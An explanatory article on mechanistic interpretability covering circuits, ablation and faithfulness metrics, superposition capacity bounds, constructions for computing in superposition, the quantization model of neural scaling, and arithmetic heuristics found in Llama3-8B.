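# How many circuits a large neural network contains, and how few of them one input needs

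## What a circuit is and what it means for an input to use only part of a network

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next fragment. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Researchers who study how these networks work internally often describe them as collections of circuits. A circuit is a set of parts of a network, with their connections, that together carry out one identifiable computation, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The simplest version of the claim is that a large model contains very many circuits and any one input needs only a few of them. If this is true, most of the arithmetic a model performs on a given sentence makes no difference to its prediction, and an explanation of the prediction can leave out most of the network.

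How much of a network an input uses depends on what counts as a part, what one does to the parts left out, and how closely the remainder has to match the original network.

### From tokens to a probability distribution

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer adds its output to this vector, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it.

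Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: for the current token, a head computes a weight for every token up to that point and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the stream. The heads of one layer work in parallel and their outputs simply add up. The other component is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix to get the activations of its neurons (typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions), passes each activation through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. The original transformer used the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Writing r for the stream, and leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer computes

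r′ = r + Attention(r), and then r″ = r′ + MLP(r′).

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, which form the output distribution.

Every component adds its output to the stream, so the final vector is a sum of contributions, and one can remove some of them to see how the prediction changes. But each layer computes its contribution from the running sum, so deleting an early one also changes the later ones.

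### Circuits, features and superposition

The current idea of a circuit goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1, not of a language model. It makes three claims, which it labels speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions in a layer's activations, which are weighted combinations of neurons (sometimes a single neuron). Each feature represents a property of the input, such as a curve at a certain angle. The second claim is that features connect through weights to form circuits. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks.

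One of their circuits ends in a neuron that detects cars. It responds when features for windows appear at the top of its field of view and features for wheels at the bottom. Many of the circuits they studied had fewer than a dozen features. The small size was part of the appeal because it makes claims about a circuit easy to refute. Someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. The evidence for the curve detectors was strong, and included a version with every weight set by hand that behaved much like the original. They called their evidence that the same circuits recur across models anecdotal.

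In the layer after the car circuit, the network spread the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detected dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car neuron. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, meaning that a network stores more features or circuits than it has neurons by letting them overlap. It works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, and it is possible because a space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Superposition would be useful in language models. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream about a hundredfold. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language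 models. Its usual sign is a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, and such neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

Work on language models has broadened the term "circuit" so that its nodes can be whole attention heads or MLP layers as well as neurons or features. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a capability, which have to reproduce the model's performance over a dataset of similar inputs, from circuits for a single query. A circuit for a capability has to include every part of the network that any input in the dataset needs, so it tends to overstate how much one input uses.

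### Three questions in one

The claim that a model holds many circuits and uses few of them runs together three questions that can have quite different answers.

How many circuits a network stores is a question about its weights alone. Nobody has a procedure for listing the circuits of a large model. In *What is a circuit?*, a forum exchange on interpretability, a reader asked about classifying even a tenth of a network's circuits. The reply was that circuits may not describe reality well enough for this to be feasible.

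The number of circuits one input uses depends on both the network's weights and the input. A network that contains many circuits does not necessarily use only a small fraction of them on each input. It could contain a million circuits and need half of them for every sentence.

A small part of a network might be enough for an input and still be of no practical help, because finding it can require running the whole network. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) kept a subset of the operations in the forward pass, called a subgraph, and removed the rest. They looked for the subgraph of a given size that best reproduces the model's output. Finding the true optimum is intractable in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, so they rank operations by the size of the vector that each adds to the residual stream. They have to run the whole model to get those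 sizes, so the search can show afterwards that a small part would have been enough, but it saves no computation on that input. It also gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest sufficient part, since a better search might find a smaller one. The result can change a lot with the rule for picking operations. A few months earlier, in *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) had used a different rule and concluded that computation in language models is generally dense, whereas the later work found pervasive sparsity.

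### What has to be fixed before there is a number

The active fraction, the share of units needed or switched on for one input, depends on what counts as a unit. Kervadec and colleagues use a graph in which each token's vector before and after every component is a node, and each operation that feeds a node is an edge. For an input of 100 tokens and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, this gives 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges. By calculation, 5,012,800 of the edges belong to attention, one for each head and each pair of positions, and only 3,101 belong to MLPs. A subgraph with one per cent of the edges could therefore include every MLP in the model. Counted by neuron, the same MLPs would be many thousands of units, all in use.

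The next choice is how to ablate the other units, which means removing their contribution to see what changes. Zero ablation sets a unit's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over some collection of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the unit's activation on a different input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain why these are different tests. Zero is an arbitrary value and can push a network into states that never occur in normal use. Mean and resample ablation keep the network closer to normal, but they remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. For example, if the input is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the replacement activations might come from the same sentence with other names. The ablated units then lose the information about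 who is who but still supply the grammar. The circuit found by this test chooses between the names, and may be far too small to produce the sentence.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure, and that seemingly minor variations changed the scores for a given circuit a good deal. One stricter test is causal scrubbing, in which the experimenter resamples every activation that a proposed explanation treats as interchangeable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) mentions early results in which even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

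That leaves the standard of match. Suppose that after "She drank a cup of" a full model gives "tea" a probability of 0.70, "coffee" 0.20 and "water" 0.10, and that two reduced copies give slightly different figures. The loosest test asks whether the most likely token is still the same. A second looks at the difference between two logits, here those of "tea" and "coffee". A third uses the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Two further measures compare whole distributions. With P for the full model, Q for the reduced one and a sum over all tokens v:

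- Total variation distance: TV = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: KL = Σ P(v) ln(P(v)/Q(v))

Total variation is the amount of probability that must move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other, and it lies between 0 and 1. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions give each token, and it has no upper limit.

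| | tea, coffee, water | Top token | Logit difference, tea − coffee | TV | KL | Loss if "tea" comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | tea | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Copy A | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | tea | 0.69 | 0.100 | 0.027 | 0.51 |
| Copy B | 0.75, 0.249, 0.001 | tea | 1.10 | 0.099 | 0.368 | 0.29 |

Both copies have the same top token as the full model, and they are equally far from it in total variation. Copy B's KL divergence is nearly fourteen times as large as copy A's because copy B gives "water" very little probability. If it gave "water" a probability of exactly zero, the divergence would be infinite. Copy B also has a lower loss on this token than the full model, although its predictions have plainly changed. Kervadec and colleagues chose total variation because KL can depend mostly on the long tail of unlikely tokens.

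Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or perturbed copies of them, made by rounding weights, pruning, dropping layers and similar treatments. Averaged over many positions, the share of top tokens that changed was close to the total variation (the median ratio was 1.05), while the ratio of that share to the square root of KL varied fourfold between models and texts. The close match with total variation may not hold for a subgraph with one per cent of the edges.

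### Two circuits in four neurons

A network small enough to check by hand shows how these choices play out. It has two input numbers, u and v, four ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(u), h₂ = ReLU(u − 1), h₃ = ReLU(v), h₄ = ReLU(v − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂ + h₃ + h₄

The neurons h₁ and h₂ form a circuit that caps u at 1, because h₂ cancels any part of u above 1. The neurons h₃ and h₄ form another circuit, which counts any part of v above 1 twice. When u = 4 and v = 0, the four activations are 4, 3, 0 and 0, and the output is 1. When u = 0 and v = 3, the activations are 0, 0, 3 and 2, and the output is 5.

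If we delete h₃ and h₄ by setting them to zero, the output for the first input doesn't change, because they were already zero, but the output for the second drops from 5 to 0. Static pruning removes the same units for all inputs, whereas contextual sparsity means that different inputs need different small sets of units. Each of these two inputs uses half of the neurons, but pruning any neuron would damage the output for one of them. So if a pruning study finds little to remove, that isn't evidence that each input uses most of the network.

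For the first input, u = 4 and v = 0, the smallest set of neurons that will do depends on the test:

| Value given to removed neurons | What has to match | Smallest sufficient set | Active fraction, in neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Whether y is positive | h₁ | 1 of 4 |
| Zero | Exact value of y | h₁, h₂ | 2 of 4 |
| Mean over the two inputs | Exact value of y | all four | 4 of 4 |

In the last row, h₃ and h₄ have to stay in the circuit even though both are inactive, because their zeros indicate that v is absent. Mean ablation would set them to their averages over the two inputs, 1.5 and 1, and raise the output from 1 to 3.5. Resampling them from the second input would raise it to 6. The neuron h₂ is active but unnecessary if only the sign of y matters.

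Every set in the table is sufficient, meaning that its units alone reproduce the output. A set is necessary if removing its units destroys the output. A set can have either property without the other. On the first input, h₁ is necessary but not sufficient for the exact value of y, because the output is −3 without h₁ and 4 with h₁ alone. Adding two neurons that copy h₁ and h₂ doubles the output on this input from 1 to 2. If only the sign matters, the original pair is then sufficient but not necessary, because the output is 1 with either the original pair or the copies alone.

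Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, put the two properties on one scale. Let m be the chosen score, for instance a logit difference:

faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(everything ablated))

Completeness is the same fraction as faithfulness, except that the score of the network without the circuit replaces the circuit's score. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. In the network with copies, the original pair gets 0.5 on both, using y as the score and zero ablation. Papers use these words differently. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reserves "faithfulness" for the KL divergence from the full model and measures sufficiency separately, by accuracy on the task. This kind of redundancy also occurs in trained networks. *Sparse Transformer* (2026)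 found that on some prompts a few neurons were enough to reproduce the prediction, but deleting them left much of the target token's probability in place.

The four-neuron network is easier to analyze than a language model for two reasons. First, it uses ReLU, while many recent models use smooth functions whose output is seldom exactly zero, so counting their active neurons requires a threshold. Second, its two circuits use separate neurons. When circuits overlap, a neuron can be active because of one circuit while the others that share it are idle, so the number of active neurons does not show how many circuits are running.

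## How many circuits fit in one network, and how many can run at once

The two circuits in the four-neuron network each had neurons of their own. A network built like that cannot hold more circuits than it has neurons, so if large models contain more circuits than neurons, some circuits must share neurons. Circuits that share neurons interfere with each other, and the interference grows as more of them run at once.

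### Interference between stored features

Suppose a layer stores m yes-or-no features, each as a random vector of length 1 in a space of d dimensions. When a feature is present, the network adds its vector to the layer's activations. A later layer detects feature i by taking the dot product of the activations with vector i. The result is 1 if feature i is the only one present. If feature j is also present, the result changes by the dot product of vectors i and j, which is their overlap.

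A random vector has no preferred direction, so on average each of the d dimensions gets an equal share of its squared length. The mean square of its overlap with any other vector of length 1 is therefore 1/d, and the typical size of the overlap is 1/√d. When k features are active, about k overlaps enter the readout. They are independent and as often negative as positive, so their mean squares add up to k/d:

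noise in one readout ≈ √(k/d)

In 10,000 dimensions, two random vectors typically overlap by about 0.01. The resulting noise in a feature's readout is 0.05 with 25 active features and 0.5 with 2,500. Suppose a feature is reported as present when its readout is above 0.5, halfway between the correct values of 0 for absent and 1 for present. With 25 active features, this threshold is ten standard deviations from either value, so mistakes almost never happen. With 2,500, it is only one standard deviation away, and about 16 per cent of the absent features are reported as present. In a layer that stores a million features, that is about 158,000 false reports alongside 2,500 real features. Even 400 active features, with a noise of 0.2, would produce about 6,200 false reports.

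The number of stored features does not appear in the formula, because an inactive feature adds nothing to the activations. Storing more features only creates more chances for a mistake. This is why superposition works as long as few features are active.

Arranging the vectors more cleverly would hardly reduce the cross-talk. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove that for m features in d dimensions, the average squared cross-talk of any linear readout is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, this minimum corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.00995, compared with 0.01 for random vectors. The random codes they tested came within 0.05 per cent of the limit.

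Reading one feature correctly is easier than reading all of them correctly at once. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculated how many dimensions a layer needs for a whole family of readouts to be reliable. In their main example, every pair of features has a unit that should fire only if both are present. The unit adds the two readouts, which should give 0, 1 or 2, and compares the sum with a threshold. The number of dimensions needed depends on whether the threshold is fixed at 1.5 or set to its best value. It also depends on whether success means that the expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero or that the chance of every output being right goes to one.

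| Standard of success | Threshold at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors goes to zero | 16 k log m (about 6,800) | 4 k log m (about 4,400) |
| Every output right, with probability going to one | 8 k log m (about 6,100) | 2 k log m (about 4,100) |

The expressions hold when log k is much smaller than log m. The numbers in brackets come from putting k = 25 and m = 1,000,000 into the full formulas, where log k still matters. The two standards differ because pairs share features. If one feature's readout is far too high, many of the pairs containing it go wrong together, so a rare event can add a lot to the expected number of errors. The best threshold is a little above 1.5 because, with 25 active features, about 25 million pairs have one active member and only 300 have two.

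All four widths are within 10,000 dimensions. With 2,500 active features, the same formulas give widths of 730,000 to 870,000 dimensions for a million features, so overlapping storage would save very little.

### From storing features to computing with them

Li and colleagues count the dimensions of the stored vector and give each pair of features its own readout unit. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and no network has that many neurons. A further problem is therefore how to compute more new features than there are neurons.

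Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a way for the pairs to share neurons. Their task, called universal AND, is to report for every pair of inputs whether both are present. The direct method uses one neuron per pair, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise 0. In their construction each neuron is instead connected to a random subset of the inputs, with a weight of 1 for each and a bias of −1, so it responds whenever at least two inputs in its subset are present. For example, a neuron connected to inputs 3, 8, 15 and 21 computes

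ReLU(x₃ + x₈ + x₁₅ + x₂₁ − 1).

This neuron cannot distinguish inputs 3 and 8 from inputs 15 and 21. But many other neurons are also connected to both 3 and 8, and their subsets otherwise differ. The average over these neurons is close to 1 if inputs 3 and 8 are both active. If input 8 is inactive, each neuron responds only if another pair of inputs in its subset is active, which is unlikely when few inputs are active. In the proof, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of neurons and grows with the square of the number of active inputs, apart from logarithmic factors.

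The construction also works if the inputs are in superposition. Hänni and colleagues report that it then needs about m^(2/3) neurons for m input features, again ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 10,000 neurons for a million features.

Errors matter more when a computation takes several steps, as useful ones do. After one layer the results might be 0.04 and 0.93 instead of 0 and 1, and the next layer would combine these errors with new ones. Hänni and colleagues therefore put error-correction layers between the layers that compute. Correction is possible because every correct value is known to be either 0 or 1. A single value x can be corrected with the function ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5), which returns exactly 0 for any x below 0.25 and exactly 1 for any x above 0.75. With the correction layers, a network of width d can emulate a Boolean circuit (a layered arrangement of logic gates)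 with about d^(3/2) gates per layer and a depth of any polynomial in d. A width of 10,000 would be enough for about a million gates per layer, as long as only a few gates output 1 on any input.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) found a limit to this compression by counting the possible tasks. Suppose a network has to compute m ANDs, each of two inputs chosen from a list of m. Each AND could be any of about m²/2 pairs, so there are about (m²/2)^m different tasks. Networks of the same architecture that do different tasks must have different weights, so the weights need at least log₂ of the number of tasks in bits, or about m log₂(m²/2).

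For m = 1,000,000 this comes to about 39 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, a single square matrix would have to be about 2,200 neurons wide. In general, m results need at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons, and d neurons can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features. The limit holds for any activation function and any pattern of connections, even if the network is allowed some mistakes. Storing m features takes only about log m neurons, so the number of features a network can store grows exponentially with width, while the number it can compute grows at most quadratically.

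Hänni and colleagues also show that if the inputs are not in superposition, a number of neurons that grows only as a power of log m is enough to compute all m²/2 ANDs. The number can be this small because computing every pair is one fixed task, so the weights do not have to specify which pairs to compute. Each AND also has its own readout, so the network does not have to write the results back in compressed form. Adler and Shavit's result does not conflict with this, because it is for networks that must select particular pairs and pass the results to another layer. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore states the gap between storing and computing for families of tasks, where one architecture must be able to compute every member. A set of features with a lot of common structure could need a smaller network.

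Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches their limit. It computes m ANDs without error, using on the order of √m · log m neurons, and copies of it can be chained to any depth. Part of it handles inputs that each affect only a few outputs (up to about 32, if there are a million outputs) by sending them to small, overlapping groups of neurons that serve as channels for particular outputs. However, the construction assumes that only a small, fixed number of inputs are active. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the resources it needs by about v · 2^v · log m. Without the logarithm, this factor is 8 for two active inputs and 10,240 for ten.

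The counting argument also limits static pruning. Even if each input activates only two features, the weights still have to specify all m results, because other inputs need them.

### Packing small networks into a large one

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the approach from AND gates, a narrow kind of circuit, to small neural networks that can compute anything. They combine T small networks into a large one that can do all T tasks, as long as each input requires at most k of them. Several neurons in the large network represent each neuron of a small one, and their average gives its value. The average hardly changes if a few of them have the wrong value because another small network is using them. If each small network has n weights, the large one needs about kTn weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of circuits that fit therefore grows with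 the number of weights, whereas it would grow with the number of neurons if each circuit had its own neurons.

Some of the mathematics was wrong because errors grew too much from layer to layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, fixed this by assigning neurons differently. Any two neurons from different circuits now share at most one neuron of the large network, and the assignment changes at every layer so that the same circuits do not keep interfering with each other.

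Let the large network have d neurons per layer and each circuit w. The main error arises in two steps. First, an active circuit's signal leaks into inactive circuits that share neurons with it. The leak has a typical size of √(kw/d), compared with a normal signal of 1. In the next layer, the weights of all T circuits are still in place, including those of the inactive ones, and they carry the leaked signals back into the active circuits. The sum over so many circuits multiplies the error by √(Tw/d). The product is

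error in an active circuit ≈ √(kw/d) × √(Tw/d) = (w/d) · √(kT).

After layer 2 the error continues to accumulate, and at layer l it is larger by a factor of √(l − 1). To take an example, let d be 10,000 and w be 10. The network then has room for 1,000 circuits with separate neurons. If it holds 10,000 circuits instead, the formulas give the following, with constant factors left out:

| Circuits active at once | Leak into an inactive circuit | Error in an active circuit, layer 2 | Error in an active circuit, layer 5 |
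|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With 100 active circuits the error is as large as the signal by layer 2, and the derivation no longer applies. These are typical errors. Linsefors and Bushnaq also ask when every circuit will work on every input, and they arrive at a maximum of about

T ≈ d²/(k²w²),

apart from logarithms. In the example, the maximum is a million circuits if one runs at a time and 10,000 if ten do. If 100 run at a time it is only 100, fewer than would fit with separate neurons. By this formula, sharing neurons pays only when fewer than about √(d/w) circuits are active, which is 32 here.

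For k = 1, the formula means that the circuits together cannot have more weights than the large network that contains them. Each circuit has w² weights per layer, and the large network has d².

The construction depends on the flat part of the ReLU function. Linsefors and Bushnaq assume that small inputs don't activate an inactive circuit, so a neuron outputs zero when no active circuit is using it. Without some such suppression, the error would grow by a factor of √(Tw/d) at every layer, or about 3.2 in the example. A neuron that an active circuit is using has to let the signal through, and it lets noise through too, so each circuit must occupy only a small fraction of the neurons. Linsefors expects this to be true of almost any network that computes in superposition over several layers.

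This does not mean that few neurons will be active. Linsefors and Bushnaq mention that about 20 per cent of the MLP neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, are active, far more than their construction would produce. But two active neurons can cancel each other's changes, as h₁ and h₂ do in the four-neuron network when u is above 1. The difference h₁ − h₂ then stays at 1 when a small disturbance reaches u, so the pair blocks noise even though both neurons are active.

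### An exact construction for one circuit at a time

The formulas for noisy circuits leave out constant factors, which could be large. *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) avoids this problem with a construction that has no error, but allows only one circuit to run at a time.

Suppose we want 64 circuits, each with four neurons per layer. If the circuits shared no neurons, each layer would need 256. Gibson's method uses 32 neurons, divided into eight blocks of four, and identifies each circuit by an ordered pair of blocks, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 circuits. To run circuit (2, 5), the network loads the input into block 2. The weights from block 2 to block 5 are the circuit's first layer. A large negative bias switches off every block except block 5, so only that layer's result remains. The data then return to block 2 through the weights of the circuit's second layer, and they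 keep alternating between the two blocks until the circuit is finished.

The network must also track which two blocks are in use. Eight neurons mark one block and three encode the other's number in binary, so the full width is 32 + 8 + 3 = 43. In general, the method fits d²/w² circuits of width w into layers of width d + d/w + log₂(d/w), rounded up, and needs two extra layers for loading and unloading.

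Apart from the 11 neurons that hold the address, each layer has 32 neurons, with 32 × 32 = 1,024 weights leading to the next layer. The 64 circuits use 16 of these weights each and have none in common, so together they use all 1,024. However, each neuron is shared by eight circuits. When one circuit runs, at most an eighth of the neurons and one sixty-fourth of the weights are active.

Gibson tested an earlier version, without the binary code, on 16,384 random circuits of width 8. They fitted into a layer of 1,280 neurons, whereas giving each circuit its own neurons would have taken 131,072. Each circuit had a single layer, which is enough to check the method because the output has the same format as the input.

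The method does not extend directly to running more than one circuit at once, because each circuit's negative bias would switch off the others' blocks. It also relies on an input that specifies which circuit to run, whereas a language model receives only text and has to determine from it which circuits are needed.

### Whether training finds such solutions

The limits on capacity apply to every network, trained or not, because a network can't have more independent circuits than its weights can specify. The constructions are weaker evidence about real models, because they show only that suitable weights exist, and training may produce quite different ones. They also assume that the work divides into many separate tasks and that each input needs only a few of them. Bushnaq and Mendel point out that nobody knows whether real data are sparse in the way that would make such circuits worth learning.

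Hänni and colleagues give one reason to think networks could learn these circuits. They prove that one can read off the AND of any two inputs from a wide enough MLP with random weights, with an error that shrinks as 1/√d. A network would then have to learn only which results to use. The theorem also means that a readable AND in a trained model is weak evidence that the model learned to compute it, since a similar readout could have existed before training.

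Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on universal AND and found that they learned dense circuits. By contrast, the theoretical constructions for the same task generally need sparse weights, so that each neuron avoids most of the irrelevant inputs.

Linsefors has a possible explanation. In her construction, the largest errors appear only from the second layer on, so a network with a single computing layer doesn't need to prevent them. She trained some one-layer networks and found that their circuits were not confined to small sets of neurons. When she added noise to the inputs, to imitate what a later layer would receive, the circuits became sparse. She describes this evidence as very preliminary. She also trained the networks to minimise squared error, which she thinks is probably the wrong objective because it only lightly penalises putting two circuits on the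 same neurons.

In a related experiment, Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks and found that the training objective had a large effect. For each network, they calculated how many features could be active at once before, in the worst case, no linear rule could read one of them. With squared error, this number fell to 1. With errors raised to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more, it rose from about 4.5 to 10.5 as the networks got wider. A negative result from a network trained on squared error is therefore hard to interpret.

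In two other experiments, trained networks contained at least part of a predicted mechanism. Adler and Shavit report that Adler and colleagues later found overlapping channels of the kind described above in toy networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. The post *Computation in Superposition* compares a handmade solution with a trained one on a task in which a network has to recognise valid pairs of first and last names. The trained network matched the handmade mechanism only in part.

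The best-known dispute concerns a toy model that Braun and colleagues published in 2025. It appears to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. A network without superposition could compute 50 of the functions and ignore the rest. The model's loss was lower than such a network's, so it looked like a trained example of computation in superposition.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the advantage to a side effect of the set-up. The model's noisy residual stream mixes its inputs, so the training targets contained a mixture of the inputs as well as the 100 ReLU functions. The researchers separated these two parts of the objective and varied the mixing strength. The advantage over the simple solution grew with the mixing and vanished without it. The model is therefore no longer the clear example of computation in superposition it had seemed to be,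 but this doesn't show that training can't produce such computation with another task or objective.

All of these experiments used networks trained on artificial tasks. Looking for shared circuits in a language model first requires a way to split its weights into parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tried this on a four-layer model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

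## Whether a large model's skills are many separate circuits

Researchers can look for circuits in a language model by splitting up its weights. They can also start from the model's abilities and ask whether these come in separate pieces that the model learns one by one and uses a few at a time.

### The quantization model

Larger models predict text better, with average loss falling smoothly as a power of the number of weights. Yet particular abilities sometimes appear quite suddenly at a certain size. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes one explanation for both patterns. In this theory, a network learns discrete skills, called quanta, each of which it either has or does not have. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. The theory holds that networks learn the most useful skills first, and that how often each skill is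 needed to predict text follows a power law.

To derive the loss, number the skills from the most used to the least used. Suppose that each token needs exactly one skill, and that it needs skill k with probability

p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1).

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The loss on a token is a if the network has the skill for it and a larger number b if not. A network with the first n skills then has an average loss of

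L = a + (b − a) × (the sum of p(k) over all k greater than n).

For large n an integral approximates this sum. The integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity is n^−α/α, so

L ≈ a + (b − a) · n^−α / (α ζ(α+1)).

The reducible loss, the part above a, is proportional to n^−α. Halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many skills. If α = 0.1, that is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many. With this α, the first thousand or so skills serve about 53 per cent of tokens, the first million 76 per cent and the first billion 88 per cent, so a good model would need an enormous number of skills that it hardly ever uses.

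If every skill uses the same number of weights, n is proportional to the size of the network, and the loss falls with size by the same power as with n. This agrees with the capacity results for superposition, in which the number of circuits that fit grows with the number of weights. For data, the exponent becomes α/(α+1) if a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill. With α = 0.1, halving the reducible loss then takes 2,048 times as much data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses this argument in a scaling law for training on repeated text, since repetition supplies no new rare skills.

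The theory assigns each token a single skill, so it assumes that an input uses only a small part of a network and does not explain why. The power law is also not good evidence for discrete skills, because other theories predict a power law without them. Sharma and Kaplan, for example, derived it from the number of dimensions along which the data vary.

### Looking for the skills

Michaud and colleagues first tried a task designed to satisfy the assumptions. It has 500 subtasks, each of which is to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contain an odd or even number of ones. Extra bits indicate which subtask to do. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

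The results for language models were less clear. Michaud and colleagues used the Pythia models, a family of similar transformers with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights (not counting those that encode the vocabulary), and recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens. For the six smaller models, α was 0.083, so halving the reducible loss would take about 4,200 times as many skills. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, as the theory predicts for a token that needs one skill, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. If skills are discrete, most tokens must therefore need several. The researchers admit that it might be simpler to think of learning as a smooth process, and they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

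Michaud and colleagues also looked for individual skills in the smallest Pythia model by comparing gradients. A token's gradient measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on that token. If two tokens depend on the same circuit, their gradients should be large for the same weights and point in similar directions. They computed gradients for 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently, then grouped the tokens into 400 clusters by the angles between their gradients.

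Many of the clusters made sense, but not all. In most of them the model was predicting the same token each time, usually for the same reason. One more abstract cluster contained places where the next number continued a sequence, whatever that number was.

If each cluster corresponds to a skill, cluster sizes should show how often the model uses each skill. An α of 0.083 implies that cluster size is proportional to rank to the power −1.083. The measured exponent was −1.24, which is compatible with this because the uncertainty is at least 0.2. But the test is weak, because such a difference in exponent matters a lot: halving the reducible loss would take 18 times as many skills if the exponent were −1.24, and 4,200 times as many if it were −1.083. The method also puts every token into exactly one cluster, although most tokens seem to need several skills.

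*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the clusters often do not correspond to interpretable skills, and that the theory usually treats skills as independent when some build on others. Abrupt learning also may not be evidence of separate circuits. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) studies the same kind of parity task and suggests that networks do not really keep their skills apart. The weights that help with frequent skills change much faster than those that help with rare ones, so a network has nearly finished learning one skill before it makes much progress on the next, and the learning curves look separate even if the circuits are not. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports the power law of subtasks by deriving it from the structure of the data, but its model suggests that networks learn the skills gradually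 and in parallel.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

A skill that looks like one ability may consist of many smaller parts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The largest model was Llama3-70B, but their main results are for Llama3-8B, which represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token.

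Researchers replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its output on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the answer shifted. They found that a few attention heads carry the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. When they set all other heads and MLPs to their average outputs over arithmetic prompts, this circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.96, scored by the logit of the correct answer.

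Within those later MLPs, 200 neurons per layer, or about 1.5 per cent, were enough for high faithfulness. Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, to an even first number or to a number within a certain interval. An automatic test matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one rule. No single rule is enough to produce 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but many raise its logit a little. Nikankin and colleagues say the model uses a bag of heuristics rather than carrying out a general procedure or simply remembering the sums it has seen.

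Deleting all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts it applies to from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points. The remaining rules still favoured the right answer on many prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting 25 neurons per layer, chosen from the rules that applied to a prompt, brought accuracy close to zero. Prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than prompts it got right, so its errors did not come from a shortage of rules. But those neurons added slightly less to the logit of the correct answer.

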